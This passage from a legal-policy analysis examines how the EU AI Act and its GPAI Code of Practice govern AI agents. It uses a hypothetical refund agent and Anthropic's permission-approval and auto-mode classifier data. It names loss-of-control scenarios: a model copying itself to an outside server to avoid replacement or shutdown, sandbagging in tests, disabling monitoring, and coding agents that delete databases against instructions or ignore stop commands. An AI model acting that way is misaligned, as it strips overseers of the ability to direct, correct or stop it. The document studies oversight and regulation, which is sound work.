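A later experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous action when an agent asks them to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or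 more earlier requests.

Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a program called a classifier checks whether each tool call is safe or risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed only six that they had stopped. Neither the classifier nor the testers caught the remaining 110 dangerous commands, about one in ten.

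Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the percentage alone does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention when they can judge a whole piece of work than when they approve commands one by one. Some users avoided the requests altogether, starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off.

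Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm, and people who choose different modes may also give the agent different tasks.

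All these results come from a company explaining why it changed its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that repeated approval requests make people careless. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about defending agents against malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files.

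From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans ran in auto mode by default, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

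### The cost of reviewing every action

As a hypothetical example, suppose the refund agent makes 400 tool calls a day and an employee spends 20 seconds reviewing each one. The review would take about 2.2 hours a day. Ten such agents would need about 22 hours of review a day, nearly the full working time of three people.

Most of those calls only look something up. If each refund takes eight calls, the agent handles 50 refunds a day. Each refund includes a payment and a message to the customer, and the shop cannot easily take back either one.

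| What the employee reviews | Reviews a day | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call | 400 | 20 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Every payment and message | 100 | 20 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Only payments above €100 (assuming five a day) | 5 | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |

The last option takes the least time, even though the employee spends nine times as long on each decision. It also avoids the long series of requests that made Anthropic's testers less careful. The saving could be even larger for many agents. According to jc-aiwiki, only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February study appeared irreversible. At that rate, about three of the 400 calls would be irreversible. A refund agent takes a much higher share of irreversible actions because every successful job ends with a payment.

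Yet the €100 threshold would have let through every €45 payment on the bad weekend. Reviewing all payments might not have helped much either, since each refund looked reasonable on its own. Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval is useful but insufficient, because large numbers of agents generate more requests than people can properly review, the steps before a request may already contain a violation, and someone can manipulate an agent into reaching the request through a series of harmless-looking steps. They recommend automatic checks that take the earlier steps into account and refer a request to a person only when necessary, with the relevant context. In the refund case, software could count payments for the same complaint and alert an employee after the twentieth in an hour.

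### Selective approval under Article 14

The wording of Article 14 permits this combination of selective approval and automatic monitoring. It requires measures that match the system's risks and level of autonomy, and it does not require prior approval outside remote biometric identification. Article 8, reproduced in EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, adds that compliance must take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If further studies confirm that people miss most of the dangerous commands in a long series of approval requests, a provider that relied only on such requests would struggle to call its oversight effective.

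Automatic monitoring cannot replace people entirely, because Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system. A classifier can select what an employee sees, but the employee must still be able to understand the agent, override it and stop it. The system can also hand control back to a person. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A shop that used a similar mechanism for a high-risk agent but assigned nobody to respond would breach Article 26.

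How quickly that person must respond is less clear, and the technical standards that may settle such details are still in draft. An alert sent at 3 a.m. on Saturday does little good if the agent keeps issuing refunds until someone reads it on Monday. The provider could make the agent suspend payments until an employee responds. This would limit losses without requiring anyone to work overnight, but customers with genuine complaints would have to wait for their money.

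## What the model provider must do about loss of control

A model provider's duties do not depend on what its customers build. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to the refund agent because Annex III does not list refunds, but the agent's language model is still a GPAI model. If that model is among the most capable, its provider must assess and reduce the risk that people lose control of it. No one else has a duty under the AI Act that concerns loss of control.

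### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission must adjust this threshold when technical progress makes it outdated.

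A provider can contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite its size, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *Obligations on GPAI providers*, an overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

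The criteria in Annex XIII for models that the Commission designates itself include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). In its answer on agents, the Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. These features do not affect whether an agent is high-risk, but they can place the agent's underlying model under the strictest duties for models. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with less computation if developers used it widely in autonomous agents.

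The class may also shrink relative to the number of capable models. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter of the Code of Practice assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to update the threshold, consider criteria based on capabilities and apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models. Under those changes, a model as capable as today's leaders could leave the class once better ones appeared, while companies kept using it in their agents.

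### What Article 55 requires

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

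Article 55 gives providers of GPAI models with systemic risk four duties beyond those that apply to all GPAI models. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, according to SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises the other two duties as tracking and reporting serious incidents and protecting the model with adequate cybersecurity.

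Article 55 leaves the details open, and most large providers follow the voluntary Code of Practice to fill them in. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still comply with the Act and show this in another way. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

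Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that, according to the Commission, these duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Legal experts she interviewed are less sure how far the AI Office's powers reach when a model causes harm during testing, before anyone has placed it on the market. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

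Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the model duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover, and its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned safety, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

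### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Code's safety and security chapter sets out a procedure that companies must complete before they release a model in the class and repeat when circumstances change.

**Identifying the risk.** A company that has signed the Code works through broad types of risk to find those its model could pose. The Code also requires it to include four risks for every model in the class, even one that seems harmless: loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.

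The Code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals among the possible causes. The provider must develop scenarios for how loss of control could happen. One scenario might involve a model that copies itself to an outside server after receiving information that its developer plans to replace it.

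The Commission's answer on agents cites five of the possible sources of systemic risk listed in Appendix 1.3. Two are the capabilities to operate autonomously and to carry out "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". The other three are the model's access to tools, the level of human oversight and the model's interactions with other AI systems. All five are features that a developer adds or uses when turning a model into an agent. The provider must consider them when it looks for systemic risks, but the appendix does not set a minimum level of human oversight for any agent.

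**Evaluating the model.** A model that looks harmless in a text-only test may behave quite differently once it has a memory, a browser and a command line. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires evaluators to match the model's expected use, for example through "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Scaffolding is the software that turns a model into an agent. Evaluators must also try to prevent sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test.

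The provider chooses the scaffolding and tools for its tests based on the integrations it plans or is considering for the model. It must also consider how developers currently use similar models, if it knows about those uses and cannot rule out that its own model will be used the same way. Coding agents with command-line access are so common that a provider would struggle to justify leaving them out. But its tests are unlikely to cover one online shop's particular combination of payment account, refund policy and customer database.

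Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or the company looked for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum length for most evaluations.

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four mandatory risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. As a hypothetical example, a model might move to a higher tier if it disabled monitoring software in more than one in 100 tests. The company must also allow a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities and safeguards can fail.

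If the provider does not find the risk acceptable, it must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. This rule is demanding, but the provider draws up the risk tiers and applies them to its own model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that giving providers extensive discretion could weaken the constraints on agents. The provider must justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, which gives some outside control. The report is normally due by the model's release, but the Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the provider submits an interim report.

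**Mitigating the risk.** Measure 5.1 of the Code requires safeguards that hold up against deliberate attempts to get around them. It gives eight examples, including filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests and opening access in stages. The seventh, the one the Commission mentions in its answer on agents, is "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents". The Code's examples of these techniques are ways of identifying models, protocols for communication between agents, and tools for tracking incidents.

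With a model identification, an online shop could recognise that its visitor is an agent and see which model it uses. A communication protocol could give agents from different companies a standard way to state what they are authorised to do. Both would make agents easier to supervise. But the seventh example is not mandatory, so a company that finds other safeguards sufficient can comply without any of these techniques.

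After release, the provider must keep gathering information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, to check whether the systemic risk is still acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, privacy-preserving logs and monitoring of the intermediate reasoning that some models produce before they answer. A material change in the model's tools, or in how developers build it into AI systems, can require a new assessment. For its most capable models, the provider must normally update its report at least every six months.

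Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

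Compliance has been inconsistent. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May 2026.

The Code also requires companies to decide who is responsible internally for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment. Under the arrangement the Code treats as sufficient, the executive who monitors risk management cannot also be in charge of research or product development. That executive monitors how the company manages its models, not the actions of a customer's agent, such as issuing refunds.

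### A deleted database and the definition of systemic risk

Suppose a coding agent fixing a bug deletes a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to touch the database. On a literal reading of the Code, this is loss of control, because the customer could not reliably direct the model.

The rest of the Code supports the opposite reading. One of its recitals says that, in case of doubt, companies should interpret the list of risks in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk. Appendix 1.2 repeats the essential elements of that definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The loss of one company's database is unlikely to have a significant impact on the EU market, however serious it is for that company.

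| Event | Systemic loss of control? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to an outside server and keeps running after its developer tries to shut it down | Yes | The developer can no longer stop a highly capable model |
| A coding agent deletes one customer's database | Probably not | The damage is confined to one company |
| A refund agent pays false claims all weekend | No | The shop can still stop it, and the loss is small |
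| A model update makes coding agents at thousands of companies ignore stop commands | Probably | The same fault spreads through many products |

A provider might still dispute the last case by arguing that weaker models also ignore commands, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The better answer is probably that the fault is dangerous on such a scale because companies give the model live access to thousands of systems, which they do only because it is so capable.

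If the model provider learns of the single deleted database, it can treat the deletion as evidence that the model tends to disregard instructions, and a series of similar reports might justify a new assessment. The deletion may even count as serious harm to property, which the provider would have to report within 15 days. The reporting rule does not require the harm to be systemic, but it is uncertain whether lost data counts as property for this purpose.

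### What the model provider knows about an agent

The Code states that its safety chapter concerns models, not AI systems, but it asks providers to take a system's architecture and other software into account "as reasonably foreseeable". A provider can foresee that some customers will connect its model to payment services, but not that a particular shop has set no limit on refunds and has nobody working on Saturdays.

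Under the documentation rules, a signatory must be able to describe how its model is integrated into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". It must also tell its customers and users about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents, but the Act's duty to report them, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk systems. The software firm behind an unlisted refund agent therefore does not have to report the agent's failures unless its contract with the model provider requires it.

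Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should follow control, as one of several principles. He points out that a model's developer cannot directly ensure that a person is involved when somebody else uses the model, and he assigns that responsibility to the deployer. This makes sense, since a shop that deploys an agent sets its permissions and decides who works at the weekend. But it leaves a gap for agents outside the high-risk categories, because Article 26 requires human oversight only from deployers of high-risk systems.

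More broadly, Gardhouse and colleagues expect rules built around separate models or systems to miss risks that arise from how people deploy agents. The refund losses fit this description well. The model has no obvious defect, the software works as designed, and the damage comes from combining the two with an open payment account.

### What the makers of agents receive

Model providers have no duty to assess loss of control if their models fall outside the systemic-risk class. They must still prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation duties do not apply if the model is also free and open-source. A firm that builds its refund agent on such a model may have no right to any documentation from the model's developer.

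For other models, Article 53(1)(b) entitles the software firm to information that helps it understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet its own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the technical requirements for integration and information about the training data. This minimum does not include the results of the provider's tests for loss of control. Those results go to the AI Office, and signatories publish summaries of them only when necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

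Teichmann compares this documentation with a "model card", a standard description of a model's intended uses, performance, known risks and failure modes. If the documentation shows that the model often misreads dates in scanned receipts, the firm behind the refund agent can make the software check the order date separately. But the firm cannot learn from the documentation how often the finished agent will approve a false claim, because that also depends on the instructions, tools and refund policy that the firm and the shop add.

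A firm that receives nothing from its model provider can complain to the Commission, which has opened a channel for companies to report suspected violations by the providers of the models they build on, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A small software firm may hesitate to report a supplier on which its whole product depends.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

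A software firm could become a model provider itself by modifying the model, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its July 2025 guidelines says that this happens only in exceptional cases. Under the guidelines' indicative test, a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. Developers often keep the original figure secret. If the firm cannot know or estimate it, the guidelines substitute one third of the relevant legal threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a few thousand support conversations uses a tiny fraction of that. Writing new instructions, adding a memory or connecting a payment account uses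 no training computation.

So a firm can turn a cautious chatbot into an agent that moves money without approval and stay far below the threshold. The test is easy to apply and spares small companies duties designed for the largest developers, but computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The Code mentions fine-tuning attacks, which use further training to weaken a model's safeguards. These attacks can require little computation.

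Teichmann still considers it unsettled when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, and suggests criteria such as how far the model's behaviour has changed or whether its new use is high-risk. The guidelines have reduced this uncertainty, but they do not bind the courts. Under recital 109 of the Act, a company that does become a provider can limit its documentation to its own changes and rely on the original developer's documentation for the rest.

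### How far safeguards in the model reach

A serious argument for concentrating duties on model providers is that a few companies develop the models inside many agents. If one of them trains its model to accept a stop command, every agent built on that model benefits, including agents whose makers have never thought about safety. Providers also have technical staff and access to the model's internal workings that a small software firm lacks.

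Appendix 1.3 lists misalignment with human intent and unreliable performance among the possible sources of systemic risk. A provider that reduces these tendencies to prevent a disaster may well prevent many smaller failures too. For example, a model that does not resist its developer's attempt to shut it down is probably also more likely to follow a customer's instruction to leave a database alone.

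The protection is weaker when the danger depends on facts outside the model. The same command can delete a disposable test database or the only copy of a company's customer records. A model trained to ask before any irreversible step would help in both situations, but it would also interrupt customers who have a good backup and want the job done. The refund agent is even harder to safeguard because it handles one plausible complaint about a cracked kettle at a time, and someone has to compare the payments to notice that 300 customers have sent the same complaint.

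A model provider that runs the model on its own servers might notice this pattern if it analysed the requests. The Code mentions privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs as one possible way to monitor systemic risks, but nothing requires the provider to search for refund fraud at a single shop. If the provider has released the model for download, it cannot see the requests, and withdrawing the model later does not remove copies that other companies already have.

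Some effective safeguards are also outside the model. For example, the classifier in Anthropic's experiment checks tool calls in the company's own coding product. A software firm that buys access only to the model does not automatically get that check and may have to build its own.

The argument therefore supports strong duties for model providers but does not show that those duties are sufficient. Article 55 requires a provider to keep systemic risks acceptable. Protection against ordinary mistakes, such as a bad refund or a deleted database, is a side effect of that work or a feature the provider offers because customers want it.

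### Model providers that sell their own agents

A company that sells an agent built on its own model knows much more about the agent than one that supplies only the model, because it has designed the tools, chosen the default permissions and written the standing instructions. It still has the duties of a model provider if it keeps the model inside its own product, because the European Commission treats those duties as applying even when the developer integrates the model into an AI system. They can also apply when a company uses a model internally for processes essential to a service it provides to others.

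This knowledge affects how the company must test and monitor its model under the Code. The company's own agent is an integration it has planned, so its evaluators must test the model with equivalent tools and scaffolding. After release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to monitor the model "as part of these AI systems". A model provider that sells a coding agent must therefore examine what its model does inside that agent, whereas one that sells only access to the model can rely more on feedback and reports from others.

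Enforcement is simpler too, because the AI Office can question one company, or one group, about both the model and the agent.

The duty to monitor is meant to help the provider assess systemic risk. The provider could meet it by analysing samples of logs and incident reports, without following individual customers' sessions. If its coding agent began deleting a customer's files, the provider might have the technical means to stop it, but neither Article 55 nor the Code would require it to have an employee or a program ready to do so.

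## What the AI Act still requires when an agent is not high-risk

The AI Act places three sets of binding duties on the companies that build and use an unlisted agent. Article 5 bans certain practices, Article 50 requires companies to tell people about some AI systems and their output, and Article 4 requires them to help their staff understand AI. Article 95 adds voluntary codes of conduct. Articles 79 and 80 let authorities intervene when an agent appears dangerous or its provider may have classified it wrongly.

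### Bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans bind providers and deployers.

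A lender might use a sales agent that adjusts its messages based on which ones led to signed contracts. The agent does not assess creditworthiness, so it is not listed as high-risk. If it began pressing people already in debt to take out loans they could not repay, the lender could breach the Act's ban on exploitation. According to Recital 29, the company need not have intended the harm. An agent that talked a customer into a €10 warranty for a kettle would probably not cause enough harm to breach either that ban or the ban on manipulation.

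In its answer on agents, the European Commission calls these two bans particularly relevant and says compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design and development, but it does not mention supervision during use. The lender therefore does not breach Article 5 merely by never reading its agent's conversations. It still has a strong reason to check them, because it could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover if the agent manipulates or exploits customers. The bans do not cover most other agent failures, such as deleting a database or paying a false claim, because these do not involve manipulating anyone.

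The bans on AI-generated non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026, could affect an office agent that can edit photos. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a provider can breach these bans without intending its system to produce such material, if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

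The recitals mention abuse detection as a possible safeguard. For providers that keep control of a system, for example through a web interface, they also mention following up cases of misuse. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the provider of an unlisted agent to monitor how customers use it, but it concerns only this kind of material. Deployers breach the new bans only if they use a system for the purpose of producing such material.

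### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Article 50(1) requires the provider to design an AI system so that people know they are interacting with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, apply this requirement to agents that can interact with the people instructing them or with others, such as those that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are already using the same approach. For example, AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, sets out the same four conditions for an interactive system as the guidelines in *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*.

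According to the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) requires only the first disclosure, so a court might not enforce the second. The second is still sensible because, for example, a hotel that receives a booking from an agent needs to know who will pay for the room.

When a provider cannot predict whom its agent will contact, it should design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. The software firm behind the refund agent knows that the agent will write to customers, so it could put a notice at the start of each chat and a label at the top of each email. A sentence in the terms and conditions would not be enough, and neither would calling the agent an "assistant" or stating that services on the website use AI.

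One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the European Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier situations, such as complaints handling. During a long exchange about a cracked kettle, the refund agent may therefore need to remind the customer that it is an AI.

The guidelines come closest to requiring oversight where they deal with the person instructing the agent. The agent should tell that person that it is an AI agent at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation, including when it relies on output from other agents. Reminders are also likely to be necessary where people need to stay aware of and in control of an agent's actions. The guidelines do not require the shop to have an approval screen, but if an employee must approve payments above €100, the screen should make clear that the request comes from an AI agent.

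Human review can remove the need for disclosure. If an employee acting as the customer's main contact properly reviews the agent's reply and sends it, the customer is not interacting directly with AI. Disclosure is still needed if an employee could step in but doesn't.

### Agents that few people see

The provider does not have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this is already obvious. Under the guidelines, it is obvious only if an average member of the expected audience would have almost no doubt. The guidelines apply this exception to code assistants available only to professional developers and to internal assistants used by trained staff who know that they are using AI, but not to help-desk chatbots whose answers people may take for human ones. If a coding agent also replied to members of the public who reported bugs, its provider could not rely on the exception for those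 conversations.

Article 50(1) also does not cover exchanges between AI systems whose output is not meant to reach a person. Very few duties may therefore apply to an agent that extracts data from a PDF invoice, checks the data against a purchase order and triggers a payment, perhaps without contacting anyone outside the accounts department. In their survey of common agents, Nannini and colleagues list Article 50 for customer-service and coding agents. For finance agents, the only AI Act rule they list is the high-risk classification for those that assess creditworthiness.

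The invoice agent could still send €50,000 to the wrong supplier. The shop's customers see what the refund agent writes and can complain, but a wrong payment to a supplier may go unnoticed until someone reconciles the accounts. Article 50 is meant to protect people from deception, so fewer of its duties apply when an agent has less contact with people, even if that also makes the agent's mistakes harder to spot.

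### Marking and labelling content

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output so that software can detect its artificial origin. Systems that only assist with standard editing, or do not substantially change what the user supplied, are exempt. Nannini and colleagues list this duty for sales and marketing agents, which write posts and personalised messages.

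Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection interoperable, but the Digital Omnibus contains no such date.

Deployers have their own duties under Article 50. They must inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, but this duty rarely applies to unlisted agents because Annex III lists such uses. Article 50(4) is more relevant because it requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

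A company whose agent posts articles about local politics would have to label them as AI-generated unless a person reviewed them and someone held editorial responsibility. This exception gives the company a reason to have someone read the articles before publication, but it may instead publish them unread with a label.

### AI literacy

Article 4 applies to the providers and deployers of all AI systems, including unlisted agents, subject to the exclusions for open-source systems and personal use. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus weakened this requirement. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular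 level.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the new rule as an "obligation of means", which means a company must make an effort but does not have to achieve a particular result. The measures must take account of what users already know, the context in which they will use the system and the people it will affect. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

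For the online shop, an hour of training might be reasonable, covering which claims the agent can pay, what false complaints look like and how to revoke the agent's access to the payment account. That would make employees better at supervising the agent. But Article 4 does not require the shop to assign anyone to supervise it, so the agent could still issue refunds on a Saturday when no trained employee is at work to see them.

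The penalty for neglecting staff training under Article 4 depends partly on who sells the agent. The Act's list of duties with a fixed maximum fine does not include Article 4, so national law determines the penalty in most cases. But if a company sells agents built on its own models, the Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office fine it for breaching any applicable provision, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A large model developer could therefore face a much higher fine than a software firm that buys its model and commits the same breach.

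### Voluntary codes of conduct

Under Article 95, the AI Office and the member states are to encourage codes of conduct under which companies apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to other AI systems. Those requirements include human oversight under Article 14. Individual providers and deployers, and the organisations that represent them, can draw up these codes. The Digital Omnibus made only a minor change, requiring the authorities to consider the needs of slightly larger companies as well as small businesses.

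A code for customer-service agents could commit software firms to logging every tool call and including a stop procedure. It could be useful because most of the requirements already exist and firms would only have to adapt them. But signing would be optional, and the Act contains no penalty for breaking the commitments. Model providers have a reason to sign the Code of Practice because it helps them show that they meet binding duties. A firm that sells an unlisted agent lacks that reason, since it has no binding oversight duty.

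### When an authority can step in

National authorities and the Commission have been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). Article 79, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, covers AI systems in general, including agents outside the high-risk categories. It applies when a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

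The authority must then evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must order the responsible company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Under Article 3's definitions, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall can include disabling systems that customers already use. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

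The refund agent's mistakes over the weekend would probably not trigger Article 79, because the shop lost only money. A coding agent that deployed a faulty update to a pharmacy's prescription software could trigger it, since patients might receive the wrong medicine.

The authority might still be unable to do much under Article 79. Suppose the coding agent manipulates nobody, its provider has met any duties under Article 50, and both provider and pharmacy have trained their staff. The authority would then find that the agent is dangerous but complies with the Act, and Article 79 allows it to order corrections only for non-compliance. Article 82 allows orders against dangerous systems that comply, but only if they are high-risk. The authority would have to turn to its general market surveillance powers or product safety law.

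An authority can use Article 79 to correct an unlisted agent only if the agent or a company responsible for it has breached one of the few duties that apply. Lacking a stop button or logs is not a breach, even if it contributed directly to harm. This is a serious weakness in a provision that seems to cover every AI system.

An authority may also hear about the problem late. Without incident reports from the provider, it may depend on the press or on complaints, which anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can submit under Article 85.

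When the same company or corporate group provides both an agent and its underlying model, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority. It can inspect premises and demand access to the agent and explanations of how it works. It can also order the company to keep relevant data, but this cannot recover logs the company never created. The Office can impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply with certain orders. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

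### Agents wrongly classified as not high-risk

Article 80 applies when a provider has used the exemption in Article 6(3) to treat an AI system as not high-risk. If an authority has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk, it must check the classification and, if the classification is wrong, require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules.

The procedure fits unlisted agents poorly because most of them never needed the exemption. If a provider claims that its office agent matches no listed use, the wording of Article 80 does not clearly cover the dispute. An authority could point to the article's heading, which refers to Annex III more generally, or examine the agent under Article 79. The authority would also have no documented assessment to start from.

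Article 80 will have little practical effect before 2 December 2027, when the classification rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. Until then, a wrongly classified agent is not subject to any high-risk requirements.

### Open-source agents

Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems from the Act, but the exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 50. An open-source refund agent falls under Article 50 because it talks to customers, and the European Commission confirms that both its provider and its deployer keep their transparency duties. An open-source agent that only matches invoices may fall outside the Act completely. Its deployer would then have no duty to support AI literacy, and an authority could not use Article 79 against it.

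The position of open-source coding agents is less clear. If only professional developers use an agent, its provider may not have to disclose that it is AI. The guidelines do not settle whether such an agent still "falls under" Article 50. One could argue that it does not, in which case the Act would not apply to it unless it produced content that needed marking. One could also argue that it does, because the exception removes only the duty to inform. The question matters because such an agent may have permission to change or delete live software.

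Much open-source agent software is a component rather than a finished AI system. For example, the developer of a library that connects a model to a browser or a payment service has no duties under Article 50. A shop that builds its own agent from the library must design the disclosure Article 50 requires, possibly without help from the people who wrote most of the software.

### People who use agents privately

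The exclusion for private users does not cover professional activity, and the guidelines treat an activity as professional if it regularly brings someone an economic benefit. A person who sells clothes online every week and lets an agent answer buyers is probably a deployer, while someone who uses the same agent to sell an old sofa is not. Employees who use an agent under their employer's authority are not separate deployers, because the employer is the deployer.

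The exclusion does not free the provider from all obligations. The provider must still ensure that an agent negotiating the price of a sofa tells the buyer it is an AI, even though the agent's user has no duty to supervise it.

A private user can give an agent access to a bank account, a mailbox and a browser, and a mistake may affect people outside the household, including everyone in the address book. Adding personal assistants to the high-risk list would not make their users responsible for oversight under Article 26, because Article 2(10) exempts private users from the duties of deployers. Lawmakers would have to change that exemption or place the oversight duty on the provider.

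### Remaining duties by role

The table covers an unlisted agent that is still within the Act's scope. It includes model providers' duties because those duties apply regardless of how the agent is classified. It excludes voluntary codes.

| Who | Duty | Type | Must anyone watch the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Give information to companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Inform | No |
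| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Prevent and monitor | No, the duty concerns the model |
| System provider | Avoid harmful manipulation and exploitation (Article 5) | Prevent | No |
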